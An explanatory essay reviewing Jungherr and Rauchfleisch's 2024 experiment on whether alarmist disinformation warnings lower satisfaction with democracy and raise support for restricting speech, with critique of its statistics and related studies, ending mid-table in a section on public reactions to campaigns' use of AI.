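# Jungherr and Rauchfleisch on the Harm Done by Alarmist Warnings about Disinformation

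## Why warnings about disinformation might harm democracy

Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch argue that alarmist warnings about disinformation can damage the democracies they are meant to protect. Such warnings overstate how far false information travels and how well it persuades, and they may leave readers less satisfied with how their democracy works and more willing to restrict speech online. Jungherr, a political scientist at the University of Bamberg in Germany, and Rauchfleisch, of the Graduate Institute of Journalism at National Taiwan University, made this argument and tested it on American respondents in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024).

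The paper distinguishes terms that people often use interchangeably. Misinformation is incorrect or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is such information spread deliberately. "Fake news" can mean false content presented as journalism, but politicians also use it as an insult for news organizations they dislike. Disinformation discourse is public discussion of all of these, and warnings against them. This definition has to be broad because most of the surveys described below asked about "misinformation" or "made-up news", and respondents seldom know whether the person behind a false story intended to deceive.

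Jungherr and Rauchfleisch object only to indiscriminate warnings, which treat digital communication as a whole as unreliable and its users as easy to manipulate, and omit how many people see false stories or change their minds because of them. They find examples in journalism, European Union communications, a 2021 ruling of Germany's constitutional court, and President Joe Biden's remark, "They're killing people," about Facebook and false claims on Covid.

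### Fear of disinformation as a "moral panic"

The argument grew out of a 2021 article by Jungherr and Ralph Schroeder of the University of Oxford. Journalists, regulators and many academics were treating digital disinformation as a leading threat to democracy, but the few studies that had measured its reach found it was small. Jungherr and Schroeder called the fear a "moral panic", a sociologists' term for public alarm out of proportion to the actual threat. They argued that it was a response to a change in who controls public attention. Editors and party organizations once decided which voices reached a large public, but digital media broke their near monopoly. Now anyone can publish, and advertising and algorithms help decide what gets attention. In Jungherr and Schroeder's account, people sense this change but can't identify it, so they focus on the most visible oddities, such as bots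 and false stories.

On this view, by drawing attention to the latest false story, the panic lets platforms, news organizations and parties avoid the harder discussion of how their own practices steer the flow of information. Jungherr made the same case to a German audience in the slides for a talk, *Wirkpotenzial und Reichweite von digitaler Desinformation* (2023) ("Potential Effects and Reach of Digital Disinformation"), where his advice begins with "Don't panic!"

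The 2021 article cited measurements to support its claim that alarm about disinformation went beyond the evidence. Its explanation for that alarm is less secure. It presented unease about the loss of gatekeepers as the most plausible cause but did not test this. The article also raised the possibility that talk about disinformation, as well as disinformation itself, might erode trust in political institutions, but conceded that nobody had yet established such an effect. The later experiment was an attempt to do so.

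The studies of reach are dated and mostly American. Allen and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up about 0.15 percent of the average American's media consumption. Guess and colleagues (2019) found that only a small minority of Facebook users shared any during the 2016 presidential campaign. On Twitter, Grinberg and colleagues (2019) found that 1 percent of users accounted for 80 percent of the exposure to fake news during the same campaign. In his slides, Jungherr also cited Moore and colleagues (2023), who used browsing records to estimate that 26.2 percent of Americans visited an untrustworthy website around the 2020 election, down from 44.3 percent in 2016. A quarter of adults is not a tiny share, but the estimate includes anyone who visited such a site, however briefly. All of these measurements predate the spread of generative AI, to which Jungherr has since extended his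 argument.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi, in *Misinformation on Misinformation*, list the idea that the internet is rife with false information among six common misconceptions. A later review, *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, found that exposure is low overall and concentrated in a narrow fringe of people with strong motives to seek out such material. The review still recommends holding platforms accountable for what they serve to that fringe, where the risk of real-world harm is greatest.

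Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge the gaps in this evidence. Some of the studies cover a single platform or a fixed list of suspect sources, and they tend to report averages, which can hide large effects on small groups. The 2020 election is also an awkward case, because a sizable part of the American public claims to believe it was stolen from Donald Trump. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch reply that political elites drove the stolen-election campaign and relied heavily on mass media, so it is weak evidence against digital communication. This is a fair defense of their claim about digital disinformation, but it will not reassure the many people who worry about political lies in any medium.

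Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also limit their argument to Western democracies. They exclude countries at war, such as Ukraine; countries with weak democratic or media institutions, such as Myanmar, the Philippines and Brazil; and countries under sustained foreign influence operations through many channels, such as Taiwan, where Rauchfleisch works. They expect digital disinformation to carry greater risk in such places and want people to take it seriously. The limited data from outside the rich democracies give some support to this caution. *Who shares fake news on social media?*, a study of social media users in six countries of sub-Saharan Africa, recorded a sharing rate of 13.8 percent for false articles linking vaccines to infertility. It compared this with the 8.5 percent of American respondents who, in the study by Guess and colleagues, had shared misinformation on Facebook at least once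 during the 2016 campaign. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the African respondents were reacting to an article researchers had just shown them, and the subject was health. Still, the American numbers don't justify a general claim that disinformation is a minor problem everywhere.

### How a warning could do harm

A warning first and most obviously affects threat perception, meaning how big a problem people think made-up news and information are in their country. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch care more about the changes in attitudes to democracy and regulation that may follow, which they call downstream effects.

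Jungherr and Rauchfleisch start from the premise that democracy requires citizens to treat their opponents' views as legitimate and to accept losing elections. A voter who reads every week that social media is full of false stories and that the public falls for them is unlikely to conclude that she has been fooled herself. She concludes that other people have been, probably the other side's supporters in particular. She then treats opposing opinions as symptoms of manipulation rather than as views to answer, and she sees little reason to accept an electoral defeat that she believes was decided by people acting on lies.

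People who believe that misinformation influences others can easily become less satisfied with how democracy is working. Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021), in *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction with democracy*, explain this through research on procedural justice, which finds that people accept decisions they dislike as long as they consider the procedure fair. Voters who think misinformation has made an election unfair therefore lose their reason to be content with the outcome, even if they have never believed a false story themselves.

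Alarmist accounts portray platforms as overrun by malicious actors, or as uninterested in doing anything about them. Readers may then want governments to step in and control speech, even if this limits free expression. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suspect that this demand for control could extend to traditional news media. They regard regulation in general as necessary, but are concerned about restrictive regulation. Jungherr (2024) observes that regulators already cite the supposed threat of disinformation to justify greater corporate and state control of digital communication.

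Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected warnings to affect some attitudes to democracy more than others. Satisfaction with democracy is a judgment of how well the system works at present, and it can shift with the news. Support for democracy is a preference for it over alternatives, such as rule by a strong leader who can bypass parliament. Earlier research had found support to be comparatively stable, and the paper explains that people hold it deeply, attach symbolic weight to it and connect it with their sense of who they are. One short article should hardly change it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch therefore predicted that alarmist warnings would lower both satisfaction and support, but added that the effect on support might be too small to observe. This caveat is sensible, but it makes the prediction difficult to refute, because finding no effect on support would count only weakly against the theory.

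Lower satisfaction with democracy is a harm done by warnings only to the extent that they exaggerate. If disinformation really did decide elections, a voter who became less satisfied after reading a warning would have learned something true, and her dissatisfaction might even be useful. The case that warnings do harm therefore depends on studies of disinformation's reach as much as on findings about attitudes.

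### The survey evidence before the experiment

When Jungherr and Rauchfleisch designed their study, researchers had mostly examined whether warnings make people trust a news item or its source less. Very little research dealt with democracy, and all of it came from surveys.

Nisbet and colleagues surveyed 2,474 Americans from an online panel between March 6 and 19, 2020, during the Democratic primaries. Respondents separately rated how strongly false or misleading news stories influence themselves and other voters. They also said how democratic they thought American politics was and how satisfied they were with the 2020 electoral process and with the way democracy was working. The more strongly people thought misinformation influenced others, holding constant its presumed influence on themselves, the less satisfied they were. The standardized coefficient was −0.22, so an increase of one standard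 deviation in presumed influence on others was associated with a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation in satisfaction. Presumed influence on others accounted for 4.7 percent of the variation in satisfaction that no other variable in the model explained. The association is modest, but it held for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

In the same survey, Democrats and independents who followed political news closely thought misinformation had more influence on others than did those who followed it less. Among Republicans, attention to news made no significant difference. The authors explain this by saying that people who follow the news hear more about misinformation, and they note that the number of American television stories mentioning the word rose from 1,875 in 2015 to 6,071 in 2019. Yet people who followed the news more closely were also more satisfied with democracy overall,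 so the finding is not an argument against following politics.

In a second survey, Jones-Jang, Kim and Kenski (2021), in *Perceptions of mis- or disinformation exposure predict political cynicism*, interviewed the same people two weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and again immediately after election day. Those who believed at the first interview that they had encountered a lot of false information were more cynical about politics at the second, even after controlling for their initial cynicism. Kim told Blue (2020), in *Misinformation May Breed Political Cynics*, that political cynicism meant the frustrating feeling that the political system is corrupt. The researchers measured perceived exposure partly because actual exposure is hard to track without intruding on people's lives, and partly because, in Kenski's view, perceptions guide opinions and behavior.

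That choice makes it unclear whether the result shows that warnings do harm. People who report having seen a lot of false information may have absorbed alarming news coverage, or they may really have seen a lot of false information. If they really saw it, the study is evidence that misinformation, rather than warnings about it, makes people cynical.

There is more direct evidence for the part of the mechanism above in which the voter blames other people's gullibility. *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (Altay and Acerbi, 2023) reports four preregistered surveys, two in Britain and two in the United States, conducted between February and April 2022 with about 300 people in each. The first survey in each country tested five possible sources of worry about misinformation, including dislike of new technology and the belief that the world is a dangerous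 place. The best predictor in both countries was the "third-person effect", the gap between how well respondents thought they could spot false information and how well they thought others could. It correlated with worry at 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States. Respondents who doubted the ability of "people in general" to spot false information worried more, but doubts about friends and family were not significantly associated with worry. About 77 percent of respondents thought people in general were more vulnerable than themselves, and 18 percent thought the reverse.

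In the second pair of surveys, respondents who were more worried about misinformation were also more willing to like and share alarmist headlines about it. If they act on that willingness, which the surveys did not check, alarm partly produces more alarm. The finding also suggests an alternative to Jungherr and Schroeder's explanation of why warnings catch on. They attribute it to a dim awareness of changes in the media system, but it may happen simply because people are quick to think strangers gullible.

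But Altay and Acerbi found a correlation, which doesn't justify the word "because" in their title, and all five factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in worry. They also report that people who think others are much more gullible than themselves tend to favor restrictions more, but that a meta-analysis found this relationship to be small at best.

None of these surveys could show that warnings cause the harm. None recorded whether respondents had seen a warning, and attention to political news is only a rough proxy. The direction of causation is also unclear. People who are already disgusted with American politics may suppose that other voters are easily misled, so dissatisfaction could produce the belief about misinformation. A general distrust of people and institutions could also produce both. Jones-Jang and colleagues controlled for earlier cynicism, which deals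 with part of the problem but does not account for whatever else happened to their respondents during an election campaign. Nisbet and colleagues said that they could not make strong claims about causal direction and asked for longitudinal or experimental work.

Some of the longitudinal research has since been published. Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* describes a 2026 article by Mortenson, Nisbet and R. Kelly Garrett, who used surveys of the same Americans taken eight times around the 2020 election. When people came to see misinformation as more widespread, or as more persuasive to others, their satisfaction with democracy was lower. Comparing each person with themselves over time rules out stable differences in temperament or upbringing as the explanation. It does not show whether perceptions of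 misinformation affected satisfaction with democracy or the reverse.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If chance decides who reads an alarmist article and who reads nothing, prior disgust with politics will be about equally common in both groups, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the article. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ran such a test in May 2022 and found that the article slightly lowered satisfaction with democracy and slightly raised support for restricting speech.

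## The 2022 survey experiment and what it found

### The articles and the questions

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch collected all their data on May 9, 2022. They recruited 1,800 American adults through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in research, and dropped ten who failed an attention check at the start. They randomly assigned the other 1,790 to three groups: 596 people read the alarmist article, 590 read the balanced article, and a control group of 604 went straight to the questions. The sample was younger than the American population (the median age was 35), had lower incomes, and included a slightly smaller share of white people. These differences matter less when comparing randomly assigned groups than they would in an opinion poll.

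Jungherr and Rauchfleisch designed both articles to imitate journalism instead of using real ones, which would have differed in many ways besides how alarming they were. Neither article contained anything false. The alarmist article cited work that people often use to illustrate the dangers of disinformation, by Vosoughi and colleagues (2018), Thorson (2016) and Mitchell and colleagues (2020), and described how governments had assessed and reacted to the problem. The balanced article cited the same work in almost the same words but contrasted it with American studies of how far disinformation reaches, by Allen, Grinberg, Guess and their colleagues.

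Readers had to keep the article on screen for at least 30 seconds. Nearly all then identified its topic in a multiple-choice question, but only about three-quarters identified the institution it mentioned. Judging by Prolific's rate of pay, the whole survey took about seven minutes. The exposure was brief, probably similar to how people read a news story on their phones.

All three groups then answered the same questions on seven-point scales. One question measured threat perception and another measured satisfaction with democracy, while support for democracy as a system was the average of six items.

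Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured support for restrictive regulation by averaging respondents' agreement with three statements adapted from the Pew Research Center, each of which named a drawback of regulation. One was that the government should take steps against online falsehoods, "even if it limits people from freely publishing or accessing information". Another was that technology companies should answer for their users' behavior, even if this leads them to restrict people's opinions. The paper prints this second statement twice, apparently by mistake, so the wording of the third is uncertain. Respondents who agreed were therefore accepting some loss of freedom, not just expressing a dislike of lies.

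Jungherr and Rauchfleisch wrote two similar new items. They asked respondents whether it is important to accept election results even if the winning side repeatedly based its arguments on information proven to be false. They also asked whether democracy works best with a free exchange of opinions, "whether they are based on proven fact or not". Without those qualifications, most people would probably have agreed automatically. In the last two items, they asked whether politicians' statements and news organizations' reports should be exempt from online fact-checking, labeling and removal. They expected alarmed readers to favor these exemptions, because fear of online falsehoods might send those readers back to established sources.

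### Results

Each coefficient below is the difference in points between an article's readers and the control group, adjusted for political orientation, education, gender and interest in politics, which respondents reported before reading anything. The 95 percent interval is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the article had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

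| Outcome | Alarmist article | 95% interval | p | Balanced article | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat perception | +0.17 | 0.03 to 0.32 | .02 | −0.81 | −0.98 to −0.63 | <.001 |
| Satisfaction with democracy | −0.19 | −0.37 to −0.01 | .041 | +0.003 | −0.18 to 0.19 | .97 |
| Support for restrictive regulation | +0.19 | 0.01 to 0.38 | .040 | +0.02 | −0.16 to 0.20 | .85 |
| Acceptance of election results | −0.10 | −0.32 to 0.12 | .37 | +0.08 | −0.14 to 0.30 | .48 |
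| Support for pluralistic debate | −0.10 | −0.29 to 0.09 | .31 | +0.01 | −0.18 to 0.20 | .94 |
| Support for democracy as a system | −0.03 | −0.14 to 0.09 | .64 | +0.04 | −0.08 to 0.15 | .52 |
| Support for privileged speech | −0.16 | −0.32 to 0.00 | .057 | −0.05 | −0.22 to 0.12 | .56 |

(The published p-values for regulation contain typing errors, ".0.40" and ".0.85". The intervals indicate .040 and .85.)

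The alarmist article had two significant downstream effects, both small. It lowered the average answer to the satisfaction question by 0.19 points, about as much as if one reader in five had moved down one point and the rest had not moved. This is about 0.11 standard deviations, since the answers had a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread around the average) of 1.67. The effect on support for regulation was also about 0.11 standard deviations.

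Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the effects "rather small but still substantial", given that the treatment groups read only one short article and Americans were already worried. The control group, which read nothing, rated the problem of made-up news 5.6 out of 7 on average, so an article had little room to raise threat perception.

The null results are more of a problem for the theory. Its central idea was that people who think the other side has fallen for lies will see no reason to accept defeat or listen to opponents. The alarmist article had no significant effect on the two items that come closest to measuring this, those on election results and pluralistic debate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's caveat about effects too small to observe covered support for democracy as a system, but not these two items.

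Still, the experiment does not show that warnings have no effect on these attitudes. The interval for acceptance of election results extends to −0.32, so the data are compatible with an effect larger than the one on satisfaction.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch predicted that reading the alarmist article would increase support for privileged speech, but if the article had any effect, it lowered that support. Support was low across the sample, averaging 1.82 out of 7. Readers of the alarmist article may have wanted tighter checks on everyone, including politicians and journalists. That would fit their greater support for regulation, but not the expected return to established sources.

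### How secure the downstream effects are

Both downstream effects are only just significant at the .05 level. The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely it is that at least one will produce a p-value below .05 by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about .007 for seven outcomes. Neither downstream effect comes close to meeting this stricter threshold, and neither does the alarmist article's effect on threat perception. The only result in the table that meets it is the drop in threat perception among readers of the balanced article. The paper's main text doesn't mention any such correction.

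The Bonferroni correction is strict, though, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had registered their hypotheses beforehand. Both effects went in the direction they predicted. If the alarmist article had no effect on the six downstream outcomes and those outcomes were independent, the chance of two or more significant results in the predicted direction would be about 1 percent. The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because the same people answered all the questions and the outcomes are therefore not fully independent. Even so, the two results together are harder to dismiss than either one alone.

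Jungherr and Rauchfleisch made one change to their registered plan, using a different method to adjust for respondents' characteristics. They report the same results with the original method, with no adjustment, and with a range of alternative models. The findings therefore do not appear to depend on a convenient choice of model. But these checks provide little evidence that a new sample would give the same results, because they all use the same 1,790 people.

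The sample was also rather small for effects of this size. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch chose its size after running simulations based on a pre-study, and they say it gave them enough statistical power to detect small effects. But judging by the published interval, if the true effect on satisfaction were 0.19 points, a repeat with groups of the same size would produce a significant result only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80 percent would require roughly 1,100 people per group. Estimates that barely reach significance in a study like this also tend to be too large, so the true effects may well be smaller than those in the table.

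In a footnote, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that the satisfaction result is borderline and ask other researchers to check how robust it is. They don't ask this about the regulation result, even though the two p-values are practically identical. In the abstract, they present greater support for regulation as an effect of the alarmist article, but for satisfaction they report only a correlation, in which people who see disinformation as a bigger threat are less satisfied. In the abstract of their 2022 preprint, *Negative downstream effects of disinformation discourse*, they had stated outright that the alarmist article lowered satisfaction.

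Jungherr has since been less cautious. His *Foundational questions for the regulation of digital disinformation* (2024) lists lower satisfaction and greater support for restrictive regulation as side effects of warnings, without mentioning their size. He did the same at a press briefing shortly before the European election of June 2024, where he also told journalists that constant alarmist coverage does the damage to democracy that people attribute to disinformation (transcript in Science Media Center Germany, *Desinformation vor der Europawahl 2024* ["Disinformation before the 2024 European Election"], 2024). The experiment cannot support that comparison, because none of its groups saw any disinformation.

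The main reason to take such small effects seriously is repetition. People meet warnings about disinformation repeatedly, from many sources, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect the effects to accumulate. They did not test this. They questioned respondents immediately after the article and never contacted them again, so the effects may have faded within a day. The effects also cannot simply add up. At 0.19 points per article, someone with the sample's average satisfaction of 3.0 would reach the bottom of the scale after about eleven articles, and by 2022 many Americans must have read far more than that. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that years of warnings may already have done much of the harm, and that their article added only a little to it. If they are right, one more warning in the United States would matter little and the effects should be larger in countries where such warnings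 are rarer, but their experiment covered only the United States.

### The puzzle of the balanced article

The balanced article lowered threat perception by 0.81 points, nearly five times as much as the alarmist article raised it. Yet its readers did not become more satisfied with democracy or less keen on restrictions. Both changes should have followed if fear of disinformation makes people dissatisfied with democracy and keen on restrictions.

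Support for restrictive regulation did not fall nearly as much as its correlation with threat perception would predict. In the control group, that correlation was 0.37. Given the spread of the answers, people who scored one point higher on threat perception scored nearly half a point higher on support for restrictions. If threat perception caused support at that rate, the balanced article should have reduced support by almost 0.4 points, but the interval in the table rules out any reduction larger than 0.16. Most of the correlation must therefore have some other source, or else support for restrictions rises when people become more worried but does not fall when they become less worried.

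Jungherr and Rauchfleisch favor the latter explanation but say their findings do not justify confidence in it. They suggest that demand for protection reacts more strongly to a threat than to reassurance. This is plausible for regulation, since someone who has favored tighter rules for years is unlikely to change their mind after reading one calming article. It is less obvious why satisfaction with democracy should work the same way, and the evidence against the mechanism is also weaker there. The correlation with threat perception was only −0.18 in the control group, so the expected gain was about 0.17 points, which the interval barely includes.

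The alarmist article poses the reverse problem, because its effects were larger than the change in threat perception would predict. It raised threat perception so little that, at the rates found in the control group, satisfaction should have fallen by about 0.04 points and support for regulation risen by about 0.08. The estimated effects were nearly five times as large for satisfaction and more than twice as large for regulation. Chance may have inflated them. The threat question may also have missed some of the added worry, because so many respondents were already near the top of the scale. Or the article may have changed these attitudes simply because it was a gloomy story about public life. A group that read an equally gloomy article on another subject would have helped to settle this, but the control group read nothing.

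Another reason to doubt that the balanced article changed minds very deeply is that respondents rated the threat soon after reading about its size, and some may have been repeating what they had just read. If so, the rating could drop a lot without a large change in belief, and the drop would probably have little further effect.

The pre-study also gives some reason to question the word "balanced". Before the main experiment, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch recruited 150 other people from Prolific, about 50 per group, to check how readers understood the articles. They asked how much of a problem made-up news was according to the article, from 1 (no problem at all) to 7 (an extremely big problem). Readers of the alarmist article averaged 6.72 and readers of the balanced article 2.19. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch take this to confirm that people perceived the articles as intended. But 2.19 is close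 to "no problem at all", and one would expect a higher score for an account of a real but limited danger. The article may have mainly reassured readers. Its readers in the main experiment did not fully accept its message, since their own threat ratings still averaged about 4.8.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch conclude that communicators can warn about disinformation without doing harm, as long as they put the danger in context. But readers took the article they tested to mean that there was little to worry about. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues distinguished balanced messages from reassuring ones in an experiment in Austria and the Czech Republic.

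The main text of the 2024 paper also compares each article only with the control group. The two articles differ by 0.17 points on support for regulation, which a rough calculation from the published intervals puts just short of statistical significance. So the evidence that balanced articles are better than alarmist ones in this respect is weaker than it sounds when one is reported as having an effect and the other as having none.

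### Whether support for regulation is a harm

Greater support for regulation, like lower satisfaction, is arguably a harm only if the warning behind it was exaggerated. A person who learns of a real danger and gives something up to reduce it has not obviously made a mistake. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch worry that public support for restrictions "at the cost of political expression" could harm democracy.

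Jungherr argues that political speech includes challenges to people in authority, so a government or company with more power over false statements also has more power over those challenges. People may then keep quiet for fear of breaking the rules, which lawyers call a chilling effect. Someone must also decide what counts as false, and Jungherr expects that in practice "factual" will tend to mean whatever agrees with what governments and other recognized authorities say. He thinks this standard is often sensible but fails when events are still unfolding or the authorities themselves are in dispute, which is when the public most needs to argue with them. Much of what people say in an open debate turns out to be wrong, often only in hindsight. Jungherr sees reliable information as the eventual result of such a debate, so he thinks it is a mistake to require it at the outset.

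In the experiment's control group, Republicans agreed more than other respondents that politicians who represent people like them often face false accusations of spreading misinformation (4.47 against 3.34 out of 7). This offers some support for his worry about who decides, since many Republicans would presumably see a regulator who penalized false statements as taking sides.

Others think doing too little is the greater danger. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Validate the Dangers of Disinformation* describes work by researchers who still consider disinformation a pressing policy concern, at a time when social media companies have cut back their safety efforts and laid off election integrity staff. To people with this view, a slight rise in public support for regulation could look like a useful correction.

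The survey items cannot show whether the increase in support for restriction was harmful. The abstract refers to "heavily restrictive regulation", but the statement about government mentions only "steps" to restrict false information. Respondents who agreed may have had in mind anything from a labeling rule to criminal penalties. Jungherr says that responsible regulation has to balance the risks of disinformation against the risks of intervening. By that standard, a rise of 0.19 points is a harm if the public already wanted more restriction than the danger justifies. The sample's average of 4.5, half a point above the middle of the scale, shows that respondents leaned toward restriction, but not whether they wanted too much of it.

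## What other experiments on warnings have found

### Satisfaction with democracy

Eberl and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's, a preregistered study in Austria and the Czech Republic with about 2,300 people in each country. They wrote three messages about misinformation. The alarmist message presented it as an imminent threat to democracy. The balanced message acknowledged the threat but stressed what individuals can do about it, and the reassuring message played the threat down.

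Eberl and colleagues found that none of the messages had a significant effect on satisfaction with democracy. They reported this in a conference abstract, where they call their results preliminary and give no effect sizes. But their sample was large. If they divided it evenly among the three messages and a control group, each group had about 1,150 people across the two countries, enough to detect an effect as large as the American one about four times in five. Their result is therefore real evidence against the idea that alarm lowers satisfaction everywhere, though it can't show that the American effect was a fluke.

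The alarmist message made people see a greater threat to democracy, and it left them more polarized than the other two messages did. If the polarization measure captured hostility toward political opponents, this result supports Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's account of how alarm harms democracy better than their own data do.

Since readers found the "balanced" article in the American experiment so reassuring, it probably resembled Eberl and colleagues' reassuring message more than their balanced one. The reassuring message reduced the perceived threat, while the balanced message made people more willing to speak up against false claims. Anyone who wants citizens to stay alert without panicking would presumably prefer the balanced message. However, that message also encouraged people to act, which may explain their willingness to speak up better than its more measured account of the threat does.

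Eberl and colleagues don't list support for restricting speech among their key outcomes, so their experiment leaves Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's other main finding untested.

A second American experiment did find that warnings lowered satisfaction, but reassurance lowered it too. Northwestern University's account of the 2026 article by Mortenson, Nisbet and Garrett describes this experiment alongside their repeated surveys. In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, they showed people one of four versions of an infographic about online election misinformation. Each version described such misinformation as widespread or rare, and as persuasive or unpersuasive. A control group saw no infographic. The analysis covered 2,177 people.

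In both groups that read that misinformation was widespread, satisfaction was 0.26 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations, lower than in the control group (p = .027 and .032). Among those who read that it was rare but persuasive, the difference was smaller and not significant. The largest difference, 0.38 points (p = .003), was among people who read that misinformation was neither common nor persuasive, a message that Mortenson and colleagues had predicted would raise satisfaction. They did not correct for making four comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to .0125, and only the 0.38-point difference would meet it.

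They offer three explanations. People may find it disheartening to learn that misinformation can't account for their country's troubles. Participants may also have reacted against a message they didn't believe, since they rated the reassuring infographic as less credible than the others. Or any mention of misinformation may be enough to remind people of bad news about democracy. If so, balanced warnings are no safer than alarmist ones. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results are evidence against this last explanation, because people who read their balanced article were just as satisfied with democracy as the control group.

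A fourth possible explanation is the way people were excluded from the analysis. Mortenson and colleagues dropped those who failed a comprehension check on the infographic, but the control group saw no infographic. They assigned about 650 people to each group, and judging by the published statistics, roughly 540 remained in the control group but only about 410 in each message group. If the people who failed the check tended to be more satisfied with democracy, excluding them would lower average satisfaction in all four message groups, whatever the message. Satisfaction was lower in all four, so this experiment supports the American finding less strongly than its size suggests.

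In an earlier experiment, Ross, Vaccari and Chadwick (2022), in *Russian meddling in U.S. elections*, gave 916 American social media users news reports about the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organization that used social media to try to influence the 2016 presidential election. The reports presented the agency's effect on Americans' behavior as either certain or uncertain. This did not significantly affect how much readers thought the agency had influenced the public in general, but it did affect how much they thought the agency had influenced Republicans and Democrats. Those beliefs were related to readers' confidence in elections and satisfaction with democracy.

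This fits the suggestion that people who read about disinformation think about particular groups of voters and not just "the public". But the experiment randomized only which report people read, not what they then believed about partisans, so the link between those beliefs and satisfaction is a correlation, with the same weaknesses as the earlier survey evidence.

### Distrust of accurate information

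Warnings can also make people doubt things that are true. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested this in two preregistered online experiments in 2020. Deepfakes are realistic fabricated recordings, such as a video of a politician saying something he never said.

For the first experiment, they filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They also made a deepfake version of the speech. Each of 1,396 participants watched one of the two videos, and about half saw a short warning above it. The warning said that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes and that computers could now manipulate videos convincingly. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that the video was a deepfake.

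The warning raised that rating by 0.5 points for the deepfake and by 0.73 points for the real video, a difference that was not significant. A useful warning would have raised suspicion of the deepfake more, but this one made people more suspicious of both videos without helping them tell the two apart.

In the second experiment, Ternovski and colleagues used real footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. They analyzed responses from 1,925 people who already knew Romney's party and so might find the clip surprising. The warning raised the share who thought the video was a deepfake from 24.2 to 34.6 percent. It also reduced the share who correctly said that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

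These effects, at 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, are larger than those on satisfaction with democracy, but the setting made large effects more likely. The warning appeared directly above the clip, so it looked like a comment on that clip, even though it did not call the video fake. People who hear about deepfakes on the news may not see a political video until days later, and the researchers did not test how long the suspicion lasts.

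Ternovski and colleagues describe their warning as the kind of alarmist message that often appears in the press, but it contained no exaggerated claims about how common deepfakes were or how many voters they had fooled. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch blame exaggeration for the harm that warnings do. If a short, accurate warning can make people disbelieve real footage, a more measured tone won't remove all of that harm.

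Better instructions might help people tell deepfakes from real recordings. A researcher on a different study reports in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both helped people spot AI-generated video and audio of politicians. This is compatible with Ternovski and colleagues' result, because their warning gave no advice on how to recognize a deepfake. They caution against assuming that all information about deepfakes has the effect they found.

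Distrust can extend beyond video. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) reports three survey experiments on fact-checking, media literacy tips and media coverage of misinformation, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced false beliefs but also made people more skeptical. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how much false information people encounter. If they rarely see any, as the American studies of reach suggest, most of the extra skepticism will be directed at accurate information.

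In *(Media Attention to) Misinformation can Undermine Trust in Scientists*, Hoes, Gessler and colleagues set out to compare the effects of news coverage of misinformation with those of untrustworthy content itself, a comparison Jungherr had made at his 2024 press briefing. They showed mock social media posts to 1,670 Americans and combined repeated surveys of 804 people with records of their online activity. According to a summary on the research database SciSpace, the two had comparable effects. This gives Jungherr's claim some support, but for trust in scientists and other sources of knowledge, not for attitudes to democracy.

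People who lose trust in one source may place more in another. Thorson, in *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust*, found that coverage of misinformation made Americans less trusting of news on social media but more trusting of print news. She thinks the coverage reminds them why traditional journalistic standards are valuable. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected such a return to established sources but did not find it. In Austria and the Czech Republic, the alarmist message instead increased trust in people's personal networks.

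Thorson found that the coverage had no measurable effect on political trust or on people's confidence in their ability to take part in politics. This is another reason to doubt that distrust of information readily leads to distrust of democracy.

Not every warning inflates people's sense of the danger. In *Is the alarm on deception ringing too loudly?*, Hameleers (2024) ran an experiment with 437 people in the Netherlands and found that a media literacy message did not make participants think that they or others faced a greater risk from misinformation. A different message, which put the threat in context and concentrated on how to recognize reliable news, led participants to think misinformation was less prominent. The results suggest that a warning can be useful without frightening people, though the sample was too small to rule out slight increases in perceived risk.

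### Reactions to deceptive AI in campaigns

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch returned to the subject with Alexander Wuttke, a political scientist at LMU Munich, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2026). They ran three preregistered studies with more than 7,600 Americans in the spring and early summer of 2024. They divide campaigns' uses of AI into operations, such as drafting speeches or planning which doors volunteers should knock on; voter outreach, such as testing messages and tailoring advertisements; and deception, such as deepfakes and astroturfing (faking support from ordinary citizens).

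The first study was a survey of 1,199 people chosen to resemble the electorate. Each respondent read descriptions of nine of fifteen campaign tasks and said whether each use worried them a lot and whether it was "not how political campaigns should act". For each category of five tasks, the table gives the lowest and highest shares of respondents who agreed.

| Use of AI | Worried | Saw a breach of campaign norms |
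|---|---|---|
| Deception | 69–76% | 64–70% |
| Voter outreach | 56–64% | 55–59% |
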